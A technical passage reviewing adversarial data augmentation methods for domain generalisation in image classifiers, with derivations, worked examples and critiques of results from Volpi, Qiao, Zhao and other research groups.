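where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, the curvature. Subtracting the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\nabla\ell + H\delta - \gamma\delta = 0$. The new feature vector is therefore

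$$v_0 + (\gamma I - H)^{-1}\nabla\ell \;=\; v_0 + \frac1\gamma\Big(I-\frac1\gamma H\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell$$

Newton's method finds the peak or trough of a function by dividing its gradient by its curvature. Here $\gamma$ modifies the curvature and keeps the step short, which makes this a Tikhonov-regularised Newton step. Inverting the matrix would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm approximates the result with gradient ascent on the pixels.

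A classifier with two classes and one feature shows the size of the step. Let the final layer's weight be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-v})$. An image with feature $v_0 = 2$ gets a probability of 88.1% for the correct class. The gradient is $-0.119$ and the curvature is $0.881\times0.119 = 0.105$. With a penalty of 1, the new feature is

$$2 + \frac{-0.119}{1-0.105} \approx 1.87$$

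and the probability of the correct class falls to 86.6%. With a penalty of 0.5, the new feature is $2 - 0.119/0.395 \approx 1.70$, and the probability is 84.5%. Solving the maximisation numerically gives 1.866 and 1.688, so the formula is very close in the first case and slightly less so in the second.

Halving the penalty more than doubles the step, from 0.13 to 0.30. The transport cost uses the squared distance, so it rises about fivefold. For small steps, $\rho$ is closer to inversely proportional to $\gamma^2$, although Volpi and colleagues describe it as inversely proportional to $\gamma$.

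The theorem also limits the error of the formula. If the ascent finds the exact maximum, then

$$\|g(x^*) - \hat g\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{L_2}{3(\gamma-L_1)}\left\{\Big(\frac{5L_0}{\gamma}\Big)^3+\Big(\frac{L_0}{\gamma-L_1}\Big)^3\right\}$$

where $\hat g$ is the formula's answer, $L_0$ bounds the slope of the loss, $L_1$ its curvature, and $L_2$ the rate at which the curvature changes. The bound is very loose at moderate penalties. In the one-feature example with a penalty of 1, it guarantees an error below 2.3, while the true error is below 0.001. At a penalty of 100 it guarantees an error below 0.0002, which is useful because the step itself is about 0.0012.

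### The surrogate as a regulariser

The second theorem describes the effect on the weights. For a large penalty the step is small, so the curvature hardly matters and the search maximises $\nabla\ell^\top\delta - \frac\gamma2\|\delta\|^2$. The best step is $\delta = \nabla\ell/\gamma$. It raises the loss by $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/\gamma$ and costs $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2\gamma)$, which leaves

$$\phi_\gamma \approx \ell + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2 = \ell + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\|\theta_y - \sum_j p_j\theta_j\Big\|_2^2$$

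Here $\theta_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. The extra term measures how far the true class's weight vector is from the probability-weighted average of all the weight vectors.

A regulariser is a term added to the loss to discourage certain weights. Ridge regularisation, for example, pulls all weights towards zero, whatever the images look like. The term here also depends on $p_y$, the probability that the classifier gives to an image's true class. With two classes it equals $(1-p_y)^2\|\theta_y-\theta_{\text{other}}\|^2/(2\gamma)$, so it is 81 times larger when $p_y$ is 0.1 than when it is 0.9. It therefore mostly affects images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about.

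Volpi and colleagues print the coefficient as $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/(2\gamma)$, in both the preprint and the published version. Their appendix supports the smaller value. The last lines of the proof put the difference $\phi_\gamma-\ell$ between

$$\frac{1}{2(\gamma+L)}\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2(\gamma-L)}\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature, but the statement they are proving omits both 2s. The theorem and the approximation in the main text repeat the omission.

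The one-feature example confirms the correction. With a penalty of 1, the surrogate exceeds the loss by 0.0080. The coefficient $1/(2\gamma)$ gives 0.0071, and $1/\gamma$ gives 0.0142. With a penalty of 10, the true difference is 0.00072, and the two coefficients give 0.00071 and 0.00142. The curvature in this example never exceeds 0.25, so the proof's bounds at a penalty of 1 are 0.0057 and 0.0095, and the true value lies between them. Without the 2s, the bounds would be 0.0114 and 0.0189, both above the true value.

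The mistake does not affect the algorithm, which searches for images and never uses the coefficient. But anyone who replaced the search with the regulariser would make the extra term twice as strong as intended. Penalties also differ by a factor of two between papers, because Zhao, Liu and colleagues leave the one half out of the transport cost. Their coefficient would be $1/(4\gamma)$, and their penalty of 1 is as strict as a penalty of 2 here.

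The same penalty in the same formula can have different effects on two networks. Doubling every feature and halving every final-layer weight leaves all predictions unchanged, but it quadruples the transport costs and cuts the regulariser to a quarter of its value.

### Where deep networks break the assumptions

Both theorems assume that every feature vector can be produced by some image, which isn't true of real networks. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, so features from such a layer are never negative. Pixel values also have limits, and some features may always rise and fall together. The search therefore has fewer feature vectors to choose from than the theorems assume. The upper bound on the surrogate still holds, because removing options can't raise a maximum. The lower bound can fail, and if no reachable image has a higher loss than the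 original, the surrogate equals the ordinary loss.

The theorems also require the penalty to exceed a bound on the curvature. For the second theorem, that bound is

$$L(\theta) = 2\max_j\|\theta_j\|_2\ \sum_j\|\theta_j\|_2$$

With ten classes and weight vectors of length 1, $L(\theta)$ is 20, so the condition requires a penalty above 20. Most of the digit experiments used a penalty of 1 or less. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the curvature for such weights is at most 1, but Volpi and colleagues also used penalties as low as 0.000001, far below that bound.

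When the penalty is smaller than the curvature, the Newton formula can move the feature in the wrong direction. In the one-feature example, the curvature is 0.105. With a penalty of 0.1, the formula gives a new feature of about 26, where the classifier would be almost certain of the correct class. The true maximum is at about $-8$, where the correct class gets a probability of 0.03%. The penalty is then too weak to keep the image near its class, so whether the old label is still correct depends on how far the ascent goes.

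The search may also not reach the maximum. Sinha and colleagues show that with a smooth loss and a large enough penalty, the pixel-space problem has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. They also prove that finding the worst image for a ReLU network is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They recommend smooth activation functions.

For the feature-space version, Volpi and colleagues require the transport cost to curve upwards in every pixel direction. A linear network with fewer features than pixels does not meet this condition, because some pixel changes do not change any of its features, but the paper says that any linear network does.

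Very large penalties can instead make the search overshoot. If the search could change the single feature directly, then with $\eta = 1$ and any penalty above about 2, each step would land further from the optimum than the last. Volpi and colleagues tried penalties up to 10,000 on the digits. Whether their search overshot depends on how strongly the features respond to the pixels and on any limits they set on pixel values.

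### Choosing among models trained with different penalties

A team that has no data from the unseen domains can't tune the penalty for them. Volpi and colleagues therefore train seven classifiers, with penalties of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 0.000001. For each test image $x$, they use the classifier $u$ with the highest score for any class:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\max_u\ \max_j\ (\theta_j^u)^\top g^u(x)$$

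The idea comes from work that uses a classifier's top probability to detect unfamiliar images. The hope is that the classifier whose training came closest to the test domain will be the most confident.

The paper describes the score as a softmax score, which is a probability, but the formula uses the raw scores before the softmax. These can favor different classifiers. For example, if one classifier gives two classes raw scores of 20 and 19, and another gives them 10 and 0, the formula selects the first, although its top probability is only 73% and the second's is above 99.99%. Raw scores from separately trained networks also have no common scale, so probabilities are the safer choice. However, a classifier can still assign a high probability to the wrong class on a domain absent from its training data.

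An ensemble can improve accuracy just by having more members, so Volpi and colleagues compared theirs with an equal number of ordinarily trained classifiers that started from different random weights. The extra members also make the ensemble larger and slower. Qiao and colleagues report that it has 31.9 million parameters and takes 22.1 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 4.54 million and 3.07 milliseconds for their own single model.

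The seven penalties may also produce less variety than their range suggests. If the search in the one-feature example could move the feature directly, 15 ascent steps from 2 would end at about $-4.5$ with a penalty of 0.001 and at $-4.6$ with a penalty of 0.000001. The true maxima are near $-1{,}000$ and $-1{,}000{,}000$, so the number of steps determines the distance and the penalty hardly matters. In a real network, several classifiers with small penalties may also train on almost the same kind of images. Across penalties from 0.000001 to 10,000, the classifiers' accuracy on the four unseen digit collections shows no clear trend.

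### Running the same loop on latent codes

The loop needs only a few changes to become a latent-space search. Inversion first gives each image $X_i$ a latent code $z_i$. The ascent then changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\Big\{\ell(\theta;(G(z),Y_i)) - \frac\gamma2\|z-z_i\|_2^2\Big\}$$

The algorithm then appends $G(z)$ to the dataset with the label $Y_i$. The training steps, the number of rounds and the growth of the dataset stay the same.

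In this version the penalty measures distance between codes, which doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so the simple gradient formula for the surrogate is exact again. One could keep the feature distance instead, but then the penalty would depend on the weights again.

The largest change is in which distributions the search can reach. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls a worst case "generator-faithful" when every allowed distribution must come from the chosen type of generator. This restriction helps keep out meaningless pixel noise, but it also excludes any domain the generator can't produce. A generator trained only on MNIST makes grey digits on black backgrounds, so no latent code will produce a digit on a coloured background like those in MNIST-M. The pixel search can at least add colour. A generator trained on more varied images would remove the limit,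 but it would also bring in data from outside the source domain.

The theorems also apply less well, because codes of 64 numbers can reach at most a 64-dimensional surface in feature space. If the classifier has more than 64 features, no code can produce many of the possible feature vectors. The Newton step may point away from the surface, and the search can then follow only the part of the step that lies along it. Because inversion is inexact, a search that barely moves can also append a slightly blurred copy of the original image.

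Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024), in *TSynD*, built a close relative of this loop for medical images. They say that pixel ascent tends to produce speckled noise, while each entry of a latent code affects a larger part of the image. Their search starts from the code of a training image, sometimes with added noise, and takes 50 or 100 steps. It has no distance penalty, and it doesn't maximise the loss, since they expect that to push images into other classes. It maximises the disagreement between several versions of the classifier, each with different units randomly switched off:

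$$U(z) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_k[p^k]\big) - \mathbb{E}_k\big[H(p^k)\big]$$

Here $p^k$ holds the class probabilities from version $k$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two versions, $U$ is 0.69 if one is certain of class A and the other is certain of class B, but 0 if both give each class 50%. The search should therefore avoid images that are simply ambiguous. In practice $U$ separates disagreement from ambiguity imperfectly, as maximising ordinary entropy gave only slightly worse results. Nothing checks that the label still applies, and an image that half the versions assign to another class may really have changed class.

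Niemeijer and colleagues also don't append their images. They make new ones for the current classifier at each training batch, and these form half of the batch. They argue that images made all at once would look too similar, because the images that confuse any one classifier tend to be alike.

They trained classifiers on 1% or 10% of six medical datasets. Their method was more accurate than ordinary training in 11 of 12 comparisons, and more accurate than adding random noise to the latent codes in 9 of 12. But the autoencoder was trained on the full training sets, and they didn't compare their method with a search over pixels, so the results don't show whether searching latent codes works better than searching pixels.

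Other recent work changes different parts of the loop. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) moves faces through the 512-dimensional latent space of an autoencoder and reports several distinct changes for each face, whereas the method of Sinha and colleagues finds one. This could add more variety per round than a single ascent from each image. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) perturbs the codes and also updates the decoder, so the same code can produce a different image later in training. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2021) perturbs the classifier's hidden features directly, so it needs no generator, but it produces no image that a person could check or label.

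## How far to push the added examples, and for how many rounds

In the method of Volpi and colleagues, the user chooses the penalty on feature distance and the number of rounds. If the penalty is strong, a changed 6 hardly differs from the original and the classifier learns little from it, but a weak penalty may let the search turn the 6 into a 0 and add it to the training set still labeled "6".

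### Rewarding images unlike the source

M-ADA (meta-learning based adversarial domain augmentation), the method of Qiao and colleagues, keeps the penalty on feature distance and adds a reward for images that look unlike the source data. The search changes the pixels of a copy $x^+$ of a training image $x$ by gradient ascent on

$$\ell(\theta;(x^+,y)) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|g(x^+)-g(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x^+ - V(x^+)\|_2^2$$

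where $V(x^+)$ is the reconstruction by an autoencoder trained on the source. An autoencoder that learned only from grey digits will probably reproduce a 6 on a coloured background badly, so adding colour earns a reward. The feature penalty should meanwhile keep the image a 6 in the classifier's features.

$V$ is a Wasserstein autoencoder, trained to lower the reconstruction error while keeping the distribution of its codes close to a chosen one. M-ADA uses it only to detect novelty. The ascent changes pixels and never searches the codes, which have 20 numbers for digits. After each round, Qiao and colleagues retrain $V$ on the new images, which should make those images less novel and push the next round toward different ones.

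SelfOracle, the filter that Riccio and Tonella tested, rejects images with a high reconstruction error, whereas M-ADA rewards them. A digit in a new style and a ruined digit can both have a high error, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

The reward does move the added images further from the source. Qiao and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.078 between the two with the reward, about 2.4 times the 0.032 they measured without it. The table compares the average accuracy they got with different rewards on the four unseen digit collections and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images.

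| Reward | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10-C, highest severity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.43 | 61.92 |
| Pixel distance from the starting image | 55.71 | 62.03 |
| Reconstruction error, ordinary autoencoder | 58.67 | 63.34 |
| Reconstruction error, Wasserstein autoencoder | 59.49 | 65.59 |

Rewarding pixel distance from the starting image hardly helps, because that reward has no gradient at the start and afterwards mostly amplifies changes the search has already made. Reconstruction error pushes the image away from the source images as a group, which seems to matter more than distance alone.

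Removing the feature penalty, which is meant to protect the label, while keeping the reward lowered digit accuracy only from 59.49% to 58.70%. The effect may have been small because the small number of ascent steps already limited how much the images changed. Accuracy was highest at $\alpha = 1$ and fell as $\alpha$ rose, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to images staying too close to the source. It was highest at $\beta = 2{,}000$ and fell slightly at larger values, where they think the images leave the data manifold.

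They derive the objective from a worst case over distributions that lie within $\rho$ of the source in feature space but at least $\eta$ away in pixel space. With this second condition, the problem no longer splits exactly into separate searches for single images. Suppose two images of a 6 swap places. Each has moved a long way in pixel space, but the dataset contains the same images, so the distribution hasn't changed. Scoring the images one by one counts both moves, so it gives only an upper bound on the penalised worst case. The algorithm also uses a reconstruction error as its reward, whereas the derivation uses pixel distance.

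### Training through a trial step

The meta-learning in M-ADA changes how the classifier trains on the added images. Each update first takes a trial step on the source data $S$,

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;S)$$

and then measures the loss of the trial weights $\hat\theta$ on the images $S_k^+$ from every round so far. The real update lowers both losses together:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[L(\theta;S) + \sum_k L(\hat\theta;S_k^+)\Big]$$

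Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the second loss is approximately

$$L(\hat\theta;S_k^+) \approx L(\theta;S_k^+) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta;S)^\top\nabla L(\theta;S_k^+)$$

The last term favours weights for which a step that lowers the loss on the source data also lowers it on the added images. Its size depends on the learning rate $\eta$. On digits $\eta$ is 0.0001, so if both gradients have length 1 and point the same way, the term changes the loss by only 0.0001. On CIFAR-10 $\eta$ starts at 0.1, so the term can be a thousand times larger.

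Meta-learning raised average accuracy by 0.94 points on digits and 1.37 on CIFAR-10-C, and reduced the variation between runs on noisy images. The novelty reward added about 4 points on each benchmark, so a team short of time should probably try the reward first.

### Rewarding uncertain predictions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues avoid the autoencoder altogether. Their method, ME-ADA (maximum-entropy adversarial data augmentation), adds the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the ascent objective:

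$$\ell(\theta;(x,y)) + \beta\,h(x) - \gamma\,\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|_2^2, \qquad h(x) = -\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$$

Entropy can distinguish between images that have the same loss. Suppose the classifier gives two altered 6s a 10% probability of being a "6". It gives the remaining 90% to "0" for the first image and spreads it evenly over the other nine digits for the second. Both images have a loss of 2.30, but their entropies are 0.33 and 2.30. With $\beta = 10$, the setting used for digits, the second image scores about 20 points higher, so the search favours uncertain predictions over confident mistakes.

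The justification comes from the information bottleneck principle, which says that a good representation $Z$ keeps what is needed to predict the label and discards the rest of the input $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $X$. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reason that images with high $I(X;Z)$, which the current network can't compress, usually indicate a large domain shift. The search should therefore raise $I(X;Z)$, and training should lower it, which they approximate with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

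Nobody can compute $I(X;Z)$ directly for high-dimensional features, so they use a lower bound. The predicted class $\hat Y$ depends on $X$ only through $Z$, so it can't carry more information about $X$ than $Z$ does:

$$I(X;Z) \ \ge\ I(X;\hat Y) \ =\ H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y\mid X)$$

Here $H(\hat Y)$ is the entropy of the predicted classes over the whole dataset, and $H(\hat Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the predicted class once the image is known. The argument assumes a deterministic network with fixed weights, which assigns each image exactly one class, so $H(\hat Y \mid X) = 0$ and $I(X;Z) \ge H(\hat Y)$.

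The step from this bound to the algorithm is weak. The algorithm raises $h(x)$ for each image, but the average $h(x)$ is only a lower bound on $H(\hat Y)$. If a classifier labels a balanced set of digits confidently and correctly, $H(\hat Y)$ is already 2.30, the maximum for ten classes, while the average $h$ is near 0. If it instead assigns 10% to each digit for every image, the average $h$ rises to 2.30, but the entropy of the averaged predictions stays the same. If $\hat Y$ is a random draw from the predicted probabilities, the average $h$ is $H(\hat Y\mid X)$, which the argument sets to zero. Raising it then lowers $I(X;\hat Y)$. Zhao, Liu and colleagues extend the result to nearly deterministic networks, but they search for images whose predicted probabilities are furthest from certainty.

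The experiments support the entropy term better than the derivation does. Adding the term took one extra line of code and raised average accuracy on the unseen digit collections from 55.5% to 58.7% over ten runs, though accuracy on USPS, the collection most like MNIST, fell by 1.3 points. A Bayesian version, which draws several sets of network weights and averages the entropy over them, reached an average accuracy of 59.3%.

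On corrupted photographs, accuracy improved most over ordinary training for noise and glass blur, and fell slightly for fog, brightness and contrast. Zhao, Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to changes in fine detail. If pixel ascent mostly alters fine detail, a longer ascent may never produce anything like fog.

### How many rounds

Volpi and colleagues found that accuracy on distant domains improved with more rounds. They report results for eleven penalties at each number of rounds $K$, and the table averages over the penalties.

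| Rounds | SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN (%) | USPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 77.3 |
| 2 | 44.0 | 77.7 |
| 3 | 44.5 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 45.2 | 77.6 |

The gains on the three distant collections get smaller after the second round but don't stop. On USPS, none of the 44 combinations of penalty and round count beat ordinary training. Volpi and colleagues suggest that training for a distant worst case sacrifices some accuracy on domains close to the source.

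Qiao and colleagues, in contrast, found that accuracy peaked at $K = 3$ and kept falling with more rounds. They attribute the decline to an excess of adversarial images, which makes training unstable, and to the images' growing distance from the source, which eventually means they no longer match their labels.

The two findings are compatible if the total distance matters more than the number of rounds. If distances added up, two rounds of M-ADA at 0.078 would reach 0.156, farther than the 0.128 reached by four rounds at 0.032. The base method may also decline after enough rounds. Besides adding distance, an extra round enlarges the dataset and runs the last search against a better-trained classifier, so neither experiment isolates the effect of distance.

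Zhao, Liu and colleagues used three rounds for digits, two for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one for PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. One to three rounds is therefore a reasonable starting range, with fewer rounds when each one pushes the examples further.

### Choosing the weights without target data

The penalty is hard to choose by the usual method, which is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. Here those images come from the source domain, and accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on other domains. *Adversarial Bayesian Augmentation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Gokhale and Yang, 2023) lists results for M-ADA and for ESDA, a method that searches over image transformations. Both score 99.30% on MNIST, which gives no basis for choosing between them,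 but on the unseen collections M-ADA averages 59.49% and ESDA averages 69.12%.

Published settings don't solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues chose $K$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by "best accuracy", apparently on the unseen digit collections themselves, which would somewhat inflate their reported accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues set the entropy weight to 1 when the test domain of PACS was paintings or photographs, and to 100 when it was cartoons or sketches. The training domains changed as well, so these values could have come from validation on the training domains. But a team that doesn't know what kinds of images its classifier will receive has no obvious way to choose between 1 and 100. Zhao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra tuning as a drawback.

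Volpi and colleagues use their ensemble for digits, but for street scenes they set the penalty to 1. An arbitrary value may do little harm in their method, because with four rounds, every penalty they tried gave an average accuracy between 51.3% and 54.5% on the unseen digit collections, compared with 50.7% for ordinary training.

A team can also build a substitute for the missing domain. CIFAR-10-C comes with extra corruption types intended for validation, although Zhao, Liu and colleagues didn't tune on them. Using such images to choose a penalty is fair as long as the final test uses different ones, but this choice favours methods that handle synthetic corruptions, which may not resemble the real change. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021), which builds on M-ADA, instead tries to quantify how uncertain the generalization is.

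Labelling a few images from the new domain, where that is possible, raises accuracy far more than the choice of penalty does. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned M-ADA classifiers on seven images per digit from the target collection, 70 in total, and average accuracy over three pairs of collections rose from 55.98% to 79.52%. Ten images per digit gave 80.88%, though fine-tuning on any target images means the task is no longer single domain generalization. The 70 images are better used for fine-tuning than for selecting a penalty, because at 60% accuracy a sample of that size has a standard error of about 6 points, too large to separate penalties that differ by 3.

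### Choosing a different direction

Later designs often change what the search can alter, instead of only adjusting how far it goes. In *Center-aware Adversarial Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization*, Chen, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2023) object that raising the loss may just make a 0 look like an 8, which is no help with a change from photographs to sketches. They give each class a centre $c_y$ in feature space and search for the image $x'$ that minimises

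$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{g(x')^\top c_y}{\|g(x')\|\,\|c_y\|}$$

The second part rewards a large angle between the image's features and its class centre. Doubling every feature doesn't change this angle, but it would quadruple the penalty of Volpi and colleagues. Classifier training then pulls the features of each class back towards its centre.

The centre-aware search keeps pixels close and pushes features away, the reverse of M-ADA, which keeps features close and encourages unfamiliar pixels. Chen, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues call ME-ADA too aggressive because a two-dimensional plot showed some of its images clustered inside other classes, while their own images stayed near the class boundary. Such plots distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

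The method with centre-aware search averages 80.56% accuracy on the unseen digit collections, compared with about 59% for M-ADA and ME-ADA. However, it also applies random convolutions, which pass each image through randomly weighted filters. Random convolutions alone reached 74.56%, so the centre-aware search accounts for at most about 6 points of the gain.

They also tried drawing random features around the class boundaries with different amounts of spread. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 79.3% and 80.3% for spreads from 0.1 to 5, then dropped to 77.8% at 10. The exact spread seems to matter little until it becomes too large.

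Another approach trains a network to transform the whole image. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* that augmentations chosen in advance are not always effective. According to Skysong Innovations, which licenses inventions from Arizona State University, their method, ALT, gives the network new random weights for each batch and trains it for a fixed number of steps to raise the classifier's error. The classifier then learns to give consistent predictions for the original and transformed images. The new weights should add variety, and the number of steps limits how far the transformation goes.

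Cheng, Gokhale and Yang replace that network with a few convolutional layers with random weights. The search adjusts each weight's mean and spread to raise the classifier's error. Drawing the weights twice gives two versions of each image. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere, so it can change colour and texture a great deal while leaving the strokes of a 6 roughly in place. This probably allows larger changes than free pixel ascent before the label becomes wrong.

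The learning rate and the number of steps set the strength, with no bound on the distance. Another term compares the weights with a fixed prior distribution. Such terms normally restrain a network, but the update as printed pushes the weights away from the prior, so it would encourage more extreme filters.

*AdvST* (2023) searches over the settings of 12 standard transformations, such as contrast and scaling. Removing them one at a time showed that accuracy on each unseen digit collection depends most on a different transformation: contrast for SVHN, colour (hue, saturation and brightness) for MNIST-M, translation for SYN and scaling for USPS. USPS digits are larger than MNIST digits, and changing pixels one by one is a poor way to enlarge a digit, which may also be part of why the pixel search of Volpi and colleagues never helped on USPS. Adding more transformations can reduce accuracy on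 particular domains.

*Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* uses Bayesian meta-learning to assess how uncertain its feature perturbations are. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) focuses on the training process rather than the images, on the grounds that adversarial examples often make only local changes. It uses the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast small differences grow in a dynamical system, to adjust the model's sensitivity to perturbations so that training explores a wider range of weights.

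Work from 2026 puts more emphasis on simulating whole domains. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* simulates domain shifts and trains the model to transfer across them without using target data. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that earlier augmentation methods can't cover styles far from the source, and uses adversarially tuned prompts and image generation instead. A generator trained on paintings and sketches can supply those styles, but comparing it with a method that uses only the source data is unfair.

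### Signs of pushing too far or too little

Before training on the new images, a team can check whether the search pushed them far enough. If the current classifier labels them almost as accurately as the originals, the search has found few hard ones. If an autoencoder trained on the source data also reconstructs them as well as it does held-out source images, they probably add little that is new. More ascent steps or a weaker penalty may help. If neither does, the search may need a different kind of change.

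Examples that have been pushed too far are harder to recognise, because the classifier finds them difficult whether or not their labels are right. People should repeat the label check on a small sample from each class in every round. They should also check images whose loss stays high after further training, as these may be mislabelled. A 0 labelled "6", for example, is hard to fit because it contradicts the other 0s in the dataset. Other warning signs are falling accuracy on held-out source images and results that vary more between training runs as rounds accumulate.

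An image can also be too far from the source in one respect and too close in another. A 6 covered in fine noise may be barely readable yet have the same size, position and stroke width as the original. Its pixel distance and loss would both be high, and further rounds of the same search would mostly add noise. Comparing simple properties of the new images, such as average colour, contrast and digit size, with those of the source would show which properties the search has left unchanged.

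## Retraining on generated images of the classifier's current errors

Most of the methods described so far alter existing images. A generative model can also create new images of the kinds that the current classifier tends to get wrong, such as a waterbird in a forest. The team then labels these images, adds them to the training set and retrains the classifier. To test whether the targeting helps, an experiment also needs a second classifier trained on the same number of images from the same generator, made without classifier feedback.

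### Labelling whole clusters of failures

Slack and colleagues ran Defuse, their loop of finding, clustering and labelling failures, on MNIST, SVHN house numbers and German traffic signs. The noise they add to the latent codes has odd settings. For MNIST, they draw it from a Beta distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, so the procedure as printed moves every entry of the latent code by about 0.5 in the same direction. They describe the noise as minimal, so their implementation may subtract the mean first.

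A Gaussian mixture model then sorts up to 50,000 failures into bell-shaped clusters in latent space and infers the number of clusters, up to 100. Five workers label each of 10 images per cluster. If the majority label differs from the classifier's prediction for more than half of these images, the cluster counts as a failure region and gets a single label. The researchers labelled the traffic signs themselves because few workers know all 43 types.

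The mixture model can also produce new latent codes, which yield 256 new images per region for fine-tuning and another 256 for testing. Fine-tuning minimises the loss on the original data plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the new images.

| Dataset | Failure regions | Accuracy in regions, before and after (%) | Test accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1 → 96.4 | 98.3 → 99.1 |
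| SVHN | 6 | 31.2 → 99.9 | 93.2 → 92.8 |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8 → 85.6 | 98.7 → 97.7 |

The fine-tuned classifiers do far better inside the regions, but those test images come from the same clusters as the fine-tuning images, so the improvement is weak evidence about other errors. Slack and colleagues call the effect on ordinary test accuracy minor. For traffic signs, though, the error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, about 63 extra mistakes on 6,315 images.

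Fine-tuning on failures that workers had labelled one by one, without clusters, gave the same 99.1% accuracy on the MNIST test set and 92.9% on SVHN, but only 58.3% and 65.4% inside the regions. Clustering therefore helped to repair particular errors but did not improve general accuracy. A comparison with fine-tuning on random decoded images, whether or not the classifier got them wrong, would show how much the search for failures contributes.

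Workers also agreed less on how to label images from the failure regions. On SVHN, an average of 66.6% of workers chose the majority label for these images, compared with 83.2% for images from other clusters, so some of the misclassified images are probably ambiguous digits.

### Searching for a prompt

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, search for prompts that make Stable Diffusion produce hard images. Each prompt consists of made-up words, and the search adjusts their embeddings $w$ to minimise

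$$\mathbb{E}\big[-L(f(\tilde x), y) + D(\tilde x, w)\big]$$

where $\tilde x$ is an image made from the label $y$ and the prompt, and $L$ is the loss of the classifier $f$. The first term falls as $f$ does worse. The second, $D$, falls as the images or the prompt come to resemble a chosen target domain, according to CLIP. The team can describe that domain in words or supply about 100 unlabelled images of it. Yeo and colleagues call the results guided adversarial prompts. One prompt serves for many images, whereas Lin and colleagues ran a new embedding search for each starting image.

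In classification tasks, the generator creates only the background and keeps the animal from a real photograph, so that the label stays correct. Generating backgrounds to raise the classifier's loss still sometimes added an elephant next to a giraffe. For wildlife photographs, the method therefore maximises the classifier's uncertainty instead of its loss.

Those photographs come from iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures. The training set had 6,000 images in seven classes, and the test images came from two camera locations absent from training. For each location, Yeo and colleagues searched for one daytime prompt and one nighttime prompt, each using 64 unlabelled photographs from that location and time of day. The main experiment added 2,224 generated images. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

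| Generated images | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no feedback | 72.94 | 73.07 |
| Prompts searched against the ResNet-50 | 83.97 | 72.61 |
| Prompts searched against the ViT | 83.87 | 77.21 |

The ResNet-50 gained 11 points over the plain prompt, but the plain prompt contained no information about the test locations. The last two rows test the effect of classifier feedback better, because both searches had that information and differed only in whose errors they looked for. Searching for the classifier's own errors gave the ViT an extra 4.6 points and the ResNet-50 an extra 0.1. Almost none of the ResNet-50's gain therefore came from targeting errors specific to it.

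Classifier feedback may matter more when fewer images are added. Yeo and colleagues also tested ALIA, an earlier method that captions photographs of the target domain and uses a language model to turn the captions into prompts. When they added 556 images instead of 2,224, accuracy fell by 9% with ALIA's prompts but by 1% to 3% with prompts that used classifier feedback.

A second experiment used the Waterbirds dataset, with training photographs that showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land, and a test set that mixed birds and backgrounds. It added as many as 839 generated images to the 1,139 originals. Searching for errors alone produced images in strange styles, and when more images were added, they helped the classifier less than images generated from the prompt "nature". Searching with both signals mostly produced the missing combinations, waterbirds on land and landbirds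 on water, though few real datasets have a gap this simple.

A third task was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph of a room. Fine-tuning on 80,000 images from 32 adversarial prompts, without target guidance, cut the average error on corrupted photographs from 4.93 to 4.36, while images from a plain prompt raised the error to 5.03. Applying artistic styles to the original photographs, with no text-to-image model, lowered it more than the adversarial prompts did, to 4.15.

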